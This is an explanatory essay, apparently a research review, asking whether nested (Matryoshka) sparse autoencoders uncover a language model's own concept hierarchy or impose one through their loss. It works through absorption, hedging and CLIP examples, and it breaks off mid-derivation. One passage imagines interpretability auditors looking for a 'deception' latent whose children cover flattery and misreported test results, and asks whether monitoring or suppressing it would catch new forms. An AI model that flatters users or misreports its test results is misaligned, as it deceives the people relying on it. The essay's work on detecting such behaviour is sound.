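# Do nested sparse dictionaries reveal a network's concept hierarchy or impose one?

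## Sparse dictionaries, feature hierarchies and the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. A newer kind of SAE, the nested dictionary, orders these parts roughly from general to specific. For example, a part for punctuation marks comes before one for commas. The result looks like a hierarchy of concepts. This hierarchy may be the network's own, or it may come from the way researchers train the dictionary and the rules they use to join the parts into a tree.

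### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector, and later layers compute from these vectors. Any information about a word that reaches the output must pass through these vectors.

Interpreting the list one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, one entry in such a list, that no short label fits because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

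The usual explanation starts from features, which are properties that the network itself represents in its activations, whether or not any dictionary has found them. Suppose each feature has its own direction in activation space, and a token's activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more if they overlap slightly. Storing features in overlapping directions is called superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but wrote that it was very unclear how much would generalise to real networks.

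*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A feature's strength is read out by projecting the activation vector onto its direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength *t*, the three projections are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, so the readout is exactly right. If two features are present at strength 1, each readout is one half. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, as if none were present. The scheme therefore works when few features are present at a time, which is what "sparse" means here.

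### The sparse autoencoder

A researcher who wants the features of a trained network faces this problem in reverse: the vectors are there to collect, but the directions are unknown. An SAE is a way of estimating them. It has *M* latents, its learned units, where *M* is usually much larger than the number of entries in the activation vector *x*. An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder turns those values back into an approximation of *x*:

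$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, with its bias, sets the condition under which one latent fires. The function σ keeps the values from going negative; in the simplest version, called ReLU, it replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

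$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which penalizes firing, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one, since otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

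As a small example, an autoencoder can use the same three directions in the plane, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as both encoder rows and decoder directions, with zero biases and λ = 0.2. For the input *x* = (2.0, 0.2), the encoder computes 2.0, −0.83 and −1.17, and ReLU leaves *f* = (2.0, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2.0, 0), so the squared error is 0.04, the penalty is 0.4 and the loss is 0.44. Activating the first latent at 2.12 and the second at 0.23 would reconstruct the input exactly, but it would raise the penalty, and therefore the loss, to 0.47. The loss here is lower with one active latent and a small error than with two active latents and no error.

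Later designs change only how training enforces sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, enough to give a chosen average number of active latents per token.

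The training loss penalizes reconstruction error and latent activity, but it doesn't measure whether latents match features. Researchers hope that the sparse description with the lowest loss will line up with the directions the network uses. They also choose the number of latents, and Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. A latent is therefore only a candidate for a feature. Bricken and colleagues are explicitly agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they think the recurrence of similar features across models supports the first view.

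### Splitting and absorption

Many concepts imply others, as being a comma implies being a punctuation mark. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines two features as hierarchical if one, the parent, is present whenever the other, the child, is. Standard SAEs handle such pairs badly in two related ways.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. For example, a small dictionary may have a latent for punctuation marks in general, while a larger dictionary trained on the same activations instead has separate latents for "punctuation mark and comma", "punctuation mark and period" and "punctuation mark and question mark". The reconstruction still contains the general direction, because each specific latent's decoder direction now includes it. But the list of active latents no longer shows that commas and periods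 have something in common.

Some splitting does little harm. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", and these two latents are easy to recombine. But when a larger dictionary splits a latent, we can't safely infer that the network makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues on data from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions, where the correct number of features is two. Although the data had no finer structure to find, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties.

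The other failure is absorption, in which a general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent now covers. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one of them fired on female words: "she", "her", "girl", and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the closest match to that latent often did not fire where a separate latent for "Lily" did. A fair label for the general latent would be something like "female names except Lily".

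The arithmetic behind this is short. Let "female name" and "Lily" be two perpendicular directions of length one, so that the activation for Mary is the first direction and the activation for Lily is the sum of both. A faithful dictionary fires two latents on Lily, each at 1, and pays a penalty of 2. Now change two things. Add the "female name" direction to the Lily latent's decoder, and subtract the "Lily" direction from the general latent's encoder row. On Lily the general latent computes 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire. The Lily latent alone supplies both directions, the reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is 1. (If the decoder direction must have length one, the penalty is about 1.41, which is still cheaper than 2.)

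Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setting. Shi and colleagues restate the argument with a parameter δ that runs from 0, the faithful dictionary, to 1, full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, and the average penalty falls steadily as δ rises, at a rate equal to the child's frequency. Training can therefore move from the faithful solution to the absorbing one without the loss ever increasing. The argument covers one family of dictionaries and does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

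Training runs confirm this, though. Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed only one condition, making feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction for feature 1 came to include the direction of feature 0. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before.

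In a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, the same group found a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" and detects such words fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but another latent specific to that word does. The "short" latent's component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but this effect disappeared when the group first removed only the latent's "starts with S" component. This is good causal evidence for one latent in one dictionary.

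The evidence from hundreds of dictionaries is less precise. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Their measure covers only the first-letter task, counts absorption only when a single absorbing latent dominates, and stops working in Gemma-2-2B's later layers, where the letter information has already moved to another token. They think it underestimates absorption. Shi and colleagues point out that the measure depends on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. The rates are more useful for comparing dictionaries than for estimating how much of any one dictionary is faulty.

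Those comparisons show that absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider and sparser. A dictionary of 300 latents has too few to give Lily its own, but a dictionary of 1,000 has enough, and a Lily latent is useful because it encodes which name appears. Once that latent exists, folding the general direction into it doesn't worsen reconstruction and reduces activity every time Lily appears. Each further latent for a common name adds another name on which the general latent doesn't fire. When every common name has a latent, the general one has almost nothing left to fire on, and absorption has turned into splitting. A higher sparsity penalty also makes absorption worse, because each reduction in activity then lowers the loss by more.

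This is a problem for anyone who wants both detail and generality. Bussmann and colleagues note that larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse in practice, and that the recommended workaround is to train a range of sizes and test each one. Keeping the dictionary small doesn't solve the problem, because latents in a dictionary too small for its data mix in parts of correlated features, an error called hedging.

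### Nested dictionaries and what hangs on them

Nested dictionaries address the problem through training. The main example is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, which Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct each activation vector by themselves, as must the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes up to the full set. If the "female names" latent is in the small inner level and the Lily latent is in an outer one, the inner level must reconstruct Lily's activation without the Lily latent. Reconstruction error would then rise if the "female names" latent failed to fire on Lily, so training discourages that failure. The outer levels can still add the detail specific to Lily.

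Public tools already use the method. McDougall and colleagues report using Matryoshka training for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. The release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) dates it to December 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reduced absorption as the benefit, but McDougall and colleagues list whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve splitting among their open problems.

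Having fewer holes in general latents is an improvement, but it does not show that the method has found the network's own hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues describe their method as organising features hierarchically, with general concepts in the smaller dictionaries and specific ones in the larger. But training a dictionary this way forces its inner level to summarise the activations with few latents, however the network is organised. Shi and colleagues object that the nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance and does not establish that the model uses it. Training also produces an ordering of latents rather than a tree, so a researcher still has to choose a rule for which outer latent belongs under which inner one. The question is whether the resulting hierarchy belongs to the network or comes from the training objective and the linking rule.

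The answer matters most to people who want to use these trees to check a model. Chanin and colleagues worry that latents meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour could miss cases, and McDougall and colleagues name auditing for deceptive planning and hidden goals as a use they hope for. Suppose an auditor finds an inner latent that seems to mean "deceiving the user", with outer latents beneath it for flattery and misreported test results. The tree could look the same whether the network computes with a general deception feature or the latent is only a good summary of several things the network handles separately. If the network computes with the general feature, the auditor can watch one latent and has some reason to expect it to fire on kinds of deception nobody has catalogued. Suppressing it should affect the whole family. If the latent is only a summary, it may not fire on a new kind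 of deception, and suppressing it may leave the behaviour in place.

Researchers faced a similar difficulty with topic models well before SAEs existed. A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of texts. It gives every topic its own set of word probabilities and treats a document as a blend of several topics. Researchers built versions that arranged topics in trees, and had to judge those trees with no known true hierarchy to compare them against.

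## What it means for a concept hierarchy to belong to the network

A tree that puts "dog" above "corgi" could accurately describe any of four things: the text a network processes, the arrangement of its activation vectors, the computation in its later layers, or the way people classify animals. All four probably have the same hierarchy for dogs, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. But their hierarchies can differ, and a nested dictionary is much better evidence about some of them than about others.

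### Data, geometry, computation and taxonomy

A hierarchy holds in the data if inputs that contain the child concept nearly always contain the parent concept ($P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child})$ is close to 1), while the parent often occurs without that child. Whether it holds can depend on the collection of inputs. Every snowplough appears with snow in a folder of winter photographs, but few do in a dealer's catalogue.

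A network may not use such a pattern even when its activations contain it. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a network that takes in two numbers and treats them as unrelated, although the pair always falls on one complicated curve in its data. The network computes its activations from those numbers, so the activations trace the curve too. Someone who studied only the activations could find the curve and wrongly conclude that the network uses it. The data can also make it hard to identify what a network does represent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

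A hierarchy holds in the geometry if the child's vector contains the parent's. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that language models represent a specific concept as a sum:

$$v_{\text{corgi}} = v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{corgi}\,\mid\,\text{dog}}$$

The second term is whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Projecting onto the "dog" direction then gives a response for every breed. A network could instead give each breed its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The concepts in the text would still form a hierarchy, since every corgi is a dog, but the vector for "corgi" would be no closer to "greyhound" than to "teapot".

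A concept hierarchy is part of the network's computation if later layers use the general concept itself. Some later step must respond to "dog" in the same way whichever breed is present, and changing only the "dog" component must change the result. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from weaker conditions, since a state can carry relevant information in an easily decoded format and still go unused. In its example, a person judges which way a field of moving dots is drifting. Their nervous system may carry the directions of single dots and small clusters, but perhaps only some of those signals affect the judgment. Researchers disagree about whether unused information counts as representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that requires both that the activations carry information about a property and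 that the system use that information for its task.

The geometry of a network's representations is an unreliable guide to how the network uses them. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It learned both well enough to make no errors on new inputs, and its last step treats them alike. Yet the simple feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the complex one for only about 5%. Because an SAE lowers its loss by reducing reconstruction error, a small inner level trained on this layer would probably favour the simple feature, although the network relies on both. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the computation uses information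 that has no readable geometry. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

Human taxonomy is the easiest of the four to check, because people have written it down. WordNet, a lexical database of English, gives each sense of a word its own entry and its own more general terms. *LEWIS* (2015) gives the example of "glass", which falls under "solid" as a material and under "container" as a drinking vessel. A sparse dictionary that departs from WordNet may still represent the network accurately. Agreement with WordNet is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the network learned from text written by people who sort the world this way.

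### What a link can mean

The lines in a concept tree can also stand for different relations. Tennis is a kind of sport, so whatever is true of all sports is true of tennis. A tennis racket can be placed under tennis because it is equipment for the game, though it isn't a kind of tennis. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) deliberately allow both relations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Their definition requires only that the child be a more specific property within the parent's scope, so that the child's presence typically implies the parent's.

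Published trees also contain looser links. Muchane and colleagues show a "marriage" latent with children for "engagement" and "divorce". These share a topic, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage. Grandien and colleagues found a parent that responds mainly to birds in flight against open sky, which their automatic labelling method named "asheville". Its children include moon imagery and plants. They attribute this group to spurious co-occurrence.

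The difference matters once links form a chain. In the same study, one tree has chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. If every link meant "is a kind of", an egg would be a bird. The rule that produced the tree can't prevent this. It links two latents when the parent is active for at least 90% of the child's activity, and a latent for rackets can meet that condition as easily as a latent for a sport.

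The type of link also determines what the tree predicts about the network. If the network represents flattery as a kind of deception, later layers should respond to flattery in whatever ways they respond to deception in general. If the flattery and deception latents only share a topic, there is no reason to expect this. For example, a latent for courtroom testimony about fraud could sit under "deception" and fire on honest text.

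### Swimming pools, billiards and angels

Two groupings from Grandien and colleagues show how much the answer depends on which sense of "belong" is used. Both come from a dictionary trained on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and is trained to place each image close to its own caption. The dictionary is related to the Matryoshka SAE, but it nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. For each image, the 64 strongest latents must reconstruct the image's vector, the strongest 128 must do the same, and so on up to all 6,144. The dictionary therefore has no fixed inner level, and the linking rule alone determines which latents are parents.

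One parent, "pool", has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. This grouping is wrong as taxonomy, because a swimming pool and a billiards table have little in common except the word "pool". The dictionary's training data contained only images, and the grouping is hard to find in those too. But CLIP's training data also included captions, which use "pool" for both. Grandien and colleagues conclude that learning from captions placed the two kinds of image close together. If so, the grouping belongs to the network's geometry.

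This makes "pool" better evidence about the network than a sensible group would be. A dictionary might group robins with sparrows because the photographs look alike. Similar looks can't explain a group of swimming pools and billiards tables, so CLIP has probably contributed something. The same researchers also trained dictionaries on DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without captions. If captions are responsible for the "pool" group, it should be missing from those dictionaries.

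It is harder to say whether CLIP computes with the group, because the answer depends on the caption. CLIP compares image vectors with caption vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes each caption as supplying the weights of a linear classifier. "A photo of a swimming pool" should therefore separate the two kinds of image, while "a photo of a pool" may accept both. The paper reports the same difficulty with "crane" and "boxer", because without context the text encoder can't tell whether "crane" means the machine or the bird, or whether "boxer" means the dog or the athlete.

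Two other studies of ambiguous words suggest that "pool" works only partly as a general category in CLIP. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) found that CLIP's encoding of an ambiguous word behaves like a sum of its meanings, and that shifting the sum towards one meaning changes the images a generator produces from it. This supports the idea that the caption vector for "pool" is close to both groups of images. But *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023), which used CLIP to match ambiguous words to pictures, found a bias towards the more common meaning, so the caption vector may be closer to images of swimming pools. A direct test would be to remove the "pool" latent's direction from the image vectors and check whether both kinds of image then match the caption less well.

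The other grouping puts angels under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers, as Grandien and colleagues suggest. The only problem may be the parent's label. If the parent means "has feathered wings", angels belong under it both in the data and in human taxonomy. If it means "bird", the error is in the dictionary or the network.

We can't tell which it is from the images that activate the latent. Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem with a brain area that responds to faces. If it responded equally to electrical outlets that look like faces, then going only by the information it carries, it would correctly represent "face or face-like object". It would misrepresent outlets only if its function were to identify people. For the angels, the relevant evidence is how CLIP uses the direction. If removing it lowers an angel's match with "a photo of a bird" but not with "a photo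 of wings", then CLIP is treating angels partly as birds.

### Two networks that share a layer

The difficulty with "pool" is general, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose two networks have the same weights up to some layer and different weights after it, so every input produces the same activations at that layer in both. These activations have three components, for "animal", "dog" and "cat", and both networks must determine whether a word names something that breathes. Network A uses the "animal" component, while Network B instead uses the sum of the "dog" and "cat" components.

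| Input | Activation (animal, dog, cat) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "cat" | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| "axolotl" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| "dog", with the "animal" component erased | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

On dogs and cats, the two networks look identical to anyone who doesn't intervene on them. But only A computes with the general concept, so only A extends its answer to an animal that has no component of its own. A nested dictionary for the shared layer is trained only on activations, so the same inputs and starting values produce the same dictionary for both networks, and the same tree if one is built from its latents' activity. If that tree has "animal" at the top, it describes A's computation correctly and B's incorrectly. The dictionary alone therefore can't show which general concepts a network uses.

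One reply is that prominent directions that later layers don't use should be uncommon in real networks, because training adjusts the early layers according to how the later ones use them. Baker and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption, though not always a justified one, that relevant, easily decoded information is probably used. This reply supports treating a dictionary as circumstantial evidence about computation, but it has limits. Apollo Research gives the example of a layer of ten neurons that together approximate the function $x^2$. The later weights use one direction in the ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products of calculating it. A dictionary trained on the layer would return several directions, probably not including the one the later weights use.

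CLIP is close to a real case of the thought experiment, since each caption acts as a different set of later weights on the same image vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) shows that when CLIP matches captions with an image of, say, an orange square beside a blue triangle, the result tends not to depend on which colour goes with which shape. Comparisons of images with images, or text with text, do not have this failure. A vector can therefore contain information that is lost in the network's main use of that vector.

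An SAE's training can take the network's later layers into account. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve a network's final output instead of reconstructing one layer's activations. On the small language model GPT-2, a standard SAE needed about 69 active latents per token to preserve the output as well as the new kind did with about 28. Much of what a standard SAE describes therefore seems to matter little for the output. A dictionary trained this way could differ between networks A and B, but the usual nested dictionary could not, because it is trained only to reconstruct activations.

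### The argument that nesting reveals the hierarchy

The case for nested dictionaries does not have to ignore any of this. It can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network has both general and specific features.
2. Ordinary sparsity training hides the general ones.
3. Nesting removes the incentive to hide them and adds no comparable distortion.
4. So the inner latents are the network's general concepts.

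The word "has" in the first premise could refer to the network's geometry or to its computation. The work by Park and colleagues supports the premise for geometry, where the representation of "corgi" contains that of "dog". This doesn't establish that later layers read "dog" separately. If the premise concerns only geometry, so does the conclusion, but an auditor who hopes to suppress deception in general needs the premise to hold for computation.

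The second premise is the best supported. Absorption lowers the training loss, and it appears both in artificial data with known features and in real language models. But the premise assumes that the network had a general feature for sparsity to hide. When a dictionary has a latent for each dog breed but none for dogs in general, sparsity may have hidden the general feature, or the network may never have had one.

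The third premise claims that nesting removes the incentive and that it adds no comparable distortion. The first claim is the standard rationale for the method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), for instance, describes the nested loss as encouraging early latents to be general and later ones to specialise, with less absorption as a result. The second claim is more doubtful, because an inner level is a small dictionary and is therefore exposed to hedging. *SAE++* (2026) describes another possible problem, which it calls prefix semantic mismatch. Every level has to reuse the same early latents, but the directions that best capture broad concepts may not be among those that best capture fine ones.

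Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because removing a reason to hide the general features doesn't ensure that the inner latents will match them. *HiPACE* (2026) examines a simple model of a parent with several children and an inner level of one latent. The average activation is the parent's direction plus a share of every child's direction, so the single latent that reconstructs best need not point exactly at the parent. Showing that the two align requires a further assumption about centring, symmetry or help from the optimiser. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones recur across training runs. If two runs on the same network produce different sets of general concepts, at most one set can be the network's complete list.

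### The rival account

The rival explanation is that any nested loss, applied to any correlated data, yields general-looking inner latents, whether or not the network has general concepts. An inner level has few latents to reconstruct many inputs, so the loss is lowest when each latent represents a direction that many inputs share. The inputs that activate such a latent look to a person like a broad category. Outer latents then correct the remaining error, so they look specific.

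*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies a Matryoshka SAE to item vectors from matrix factorization, which predicts what a user will like by multiplying the user's vector with the item's. The nested levels range from 5 to 50 latents, and the paper gives the usual rationale that early latents will capture broad factors and later ones refinements. But such a recommender has no later layers that could use "comedy" before "romantic comedy". The loss and the correlations between items are enough to explain any general-looking latents that appear.

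*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that an SAE misses concepts that break them. A ReLU encoder, for example, can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. The paper gives the rival view broader support, but by analogy, because it studies encoders and not nested losses.

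Muchane and colleagues go further than nesting and build the tree into the dictionary, so that a child latent can't fire unless its parent does. On a language model, they found many children that made sense. When Grandien and colleagues trained the same design on image models, parents and children fired together as required, but many of the children had no discernible meaning. The design can therefore guarantee the form of a hierarchy without giving it sensible content. This also counts against the strongest version of the rival view, that any imposed hierarchy will look convincing. For an imposed hierarchy to look convincing, the data must contain correlations that people can name, as human text certainly does.

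A nested dictionary trained on a language model should have general-looking inner latents whether it reveals a hierarchy or imposes one, so finding them does little to decide between the two. A more informative test is to train the same dictionary on a network that cannot have learned any concepts, such as a copy with random weights. If the inner latents look just as general there, their generality is not evidence of learned structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common automatic scores failed to separate trained networks from random ones, which makes this possibility worth taking seriously. However, a network with random weights still passes on patterns from the input text, so this test can't distinguish the influence of the data from that of the loss.

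Another test is to keep the network fixed and retrain the dictionary on a different mix of text. Because the network hasn't changed, a parent that disappears when legal documents replace news stories probably reflected the mix. According to Apollo Research, the latents that SAEs find depend heavily on their training data. A parent that survives could still be one that no later layer uses, as in network B. Only an intervention can rule that out. The experimenter erases the general component, leaves the specific ones in place, and checks whether behaviour changes across the whole family, including members that weren't used to build the tree.

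Different parts of one tree can get different results on these tests. "Animal" might pass all of them while "asheville" fails. A parent latent might match a real feature even though the linking rule assigns it the wrong children. The same network might also contain both readers from the thought experiment, with one later component using "animal" to predict whether something breathes and another using "dog" and "cat" separately to predict what the thing eats. In that case, "animal" is the network's own concept only for the first task.

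## What nested training rewards and what it guarantees

With only two or three features, a nested loss is simple enough to minimise by hand. Doing so partly tests the rival account, because it shows when the best inner latent matches a real parent and when it suggests one that doesn't exist.

### The loss and its variants

Number the latents from 1 to *M*, and write $d_i$ for the direction that latent *i* adds to the reconstruction. The first *m* latents alone reconstruct the activation vector as

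$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

An ordinary SAE trains on the error of the full reconstruction, $\hat{x}_M$. The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues adds up the errors of several prefixes, where a prefix is the first *m* latents for some *m*:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in S} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

*S* is the list of level sizes, and the last term is a small correction that keeps latents from going permanently silent.

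The encoder runs once for each activation vector. In the Gemma-2-2B version, the sparsity rule picks the active latents from the whole dictionary, and each level uses whichever of them fall inside its prefix. An inner level therefore has no separate limit on its active latents, and in practice it contains most of the active latents in the dictionary. In a dictionary of 36,864 latents that Bussmann and colleagues trained, about 32 were active per token, and 22 of those came from the first 2,304, or 6% of the dictionary. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) report almost the same split in *Tree SAE* for a Matryoshka SAE on GPT-2, with 21 of 32 active latents coming from the first 6%. Training rewards inner latents for firing often because an innermost latent can reduce every error in the formula's sum, while an outermost latent can reduce only one.

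The level sizes can be fixed or random. Fixed prefixes rank the levels but not the latents within a level. Random prefixes change with every batch, so a boundary can fall between any two latents, which creates some pressure to rank them all. In their experiments on artificial data, Bussmann and colleagues drew ten sizes per batch and always included the full dictionary. The two versions scored similarly, and the group used fixed prefixes for its main experiment. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) treats every latent as its own level, which makes the ranking strict.

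*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Matryoshka name for a different loss, the kind behind the CLIP dictionary with the "pool" group:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{k \in K} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ uses the *k* strongest latents for that input, so the nesting is in the number of active latents. This is meant to avoid two drawbacks of ordinary sparsity methods. A penalty on latent values shrinks them, and a single fixed number of active latents is rigid. The Lily example shows that the two losses treat general concepts very differently.

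### Why a hole raises the nested loss

In that example, a flat dictionary uses one fewer active latent because the Lily latent supplies both the "female name" and "Lily" directions, which are perpendicular and each have length one. A nested version would put the general latent in the inner level and the Lily latent in the outer one.

| General latent on Lily | Inner error | Full error | Active latents |
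|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stays silent | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The hole still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it adds 1 to the inner error. If several levels contain the general latent but not the Lily latent, it adds 1 to the error of each. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the hole lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than the number of such levels. In a flat dictionary, it lowers the loss at any λ above zero.

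If the penalty depends on the latents' values instead of how many fire, the loss is still lowest when the general latent fires slightly less on Lily than on Mary. Weakening the general latent slightly on Lily lowers the penalty in proportion to the change, but raises the inner error only in proportion to the change's square. With two levels and λ = 0.2, the best values are about 0.9 on Lily and 0.95 on Mary.

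This protection depends on a level boundary between the two latents. If both are among the first 2,048, every term in the loss includes both, and the hole doesn't increase the loss. Absorption can therefore still occur inside a nested dictionary's innermost level, where the most general latents are supposed to be.

Nesting the number of active latents has the opposite effect. If the smallest budget is one latent, the faithful dictionary can supply only half of Lily's activation at that budget, leaving an error of 1. The dictionary with the hole supplies all of it, because its Lily latent carries both directions. This loss therefore rewards absorption whenever its smaller budgets are tight, as does an ordinary TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents per input.

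### What earns a place in the inner level

Closing holes does not determine which latents go in the inner level in the first place. Suppose all features have perpendicular directions and each has its own latent. Leaving a feature out of a level adds this much to that level's average error:

$$\text{frequency} \times \text{strength}^2$$

In a dictionary with five levels, a feature whose latent is in the outermost group is missing from four levels, so the error from omitting it enters the loss four times. The loss is lowest when the innermost level contains the features whose omission adds the most error.

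This formula does not include generality. A feature present on 30% of tokens at strength 1 scores 0.30, while one present on 5% of tokens at strength 3 scores 0.45 and takes precedence. The ordering often resembles a ranking by generality because a parent is at least as frequent as any of its children, so it scores higher if their strengths are similar. But if a parent is present on 40% of inputs and one of its children on 10%, the child takes the inner place when its own component is more than twice as strong as the parent's.

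The linear version of this problem has an exact solution. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) trained autoencoders while repeatedly cutting off all the units after a randomly chosen position. An ordinary linear autoencoder learns the right subspace, but its individual directions can be any invertible mixture of the right ones. The paper proves that if the directions must also be perpendicular and of equal length, nested dropout has a single solution, the principal components of the data in order. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) averages the loss over the possible cuts instead of sampling them, which gives a weighted sum over prefixes like the Matryoshka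 SAE's loss.

Principal components exist for any data, including noise that varies more in some directions than in others. They are ordered by how much variance they explain, but that doesn't make the second component a kind of the first. A nested loss on its own gives no better reason to read its ordering as a hierarchy of concepts. SAE latents are easier to name than principal components because their activations are sparse and can't be negative, so the linear result is only a guide to the SAE case.

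### When the parent is real

So far, each latent has matched one feature exactly. When features occur together, an inner level usually does better by mixing them, which is called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes hedging to reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty.

The simplest case has one inner latent, a parent direction *p* and a child direction *c*, perpendicular and of length one. The parent occurs alone with probability *a* = 0.3, and the parent and child occur together with probability *b* = 0.1. Otherwise the activation is zero. There are no biases, and the latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding:

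$$d = \cos\theta\; p + \sin\theta\; c$$

At θ = 0, the latent points exactly at the parent. For an input *x*, the latent's value is $d \cdot x$, and the remaining error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. For the parent alone, this is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$. For the parent with the child, it is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = a \sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

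Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \theta \approx 17^\circ$$

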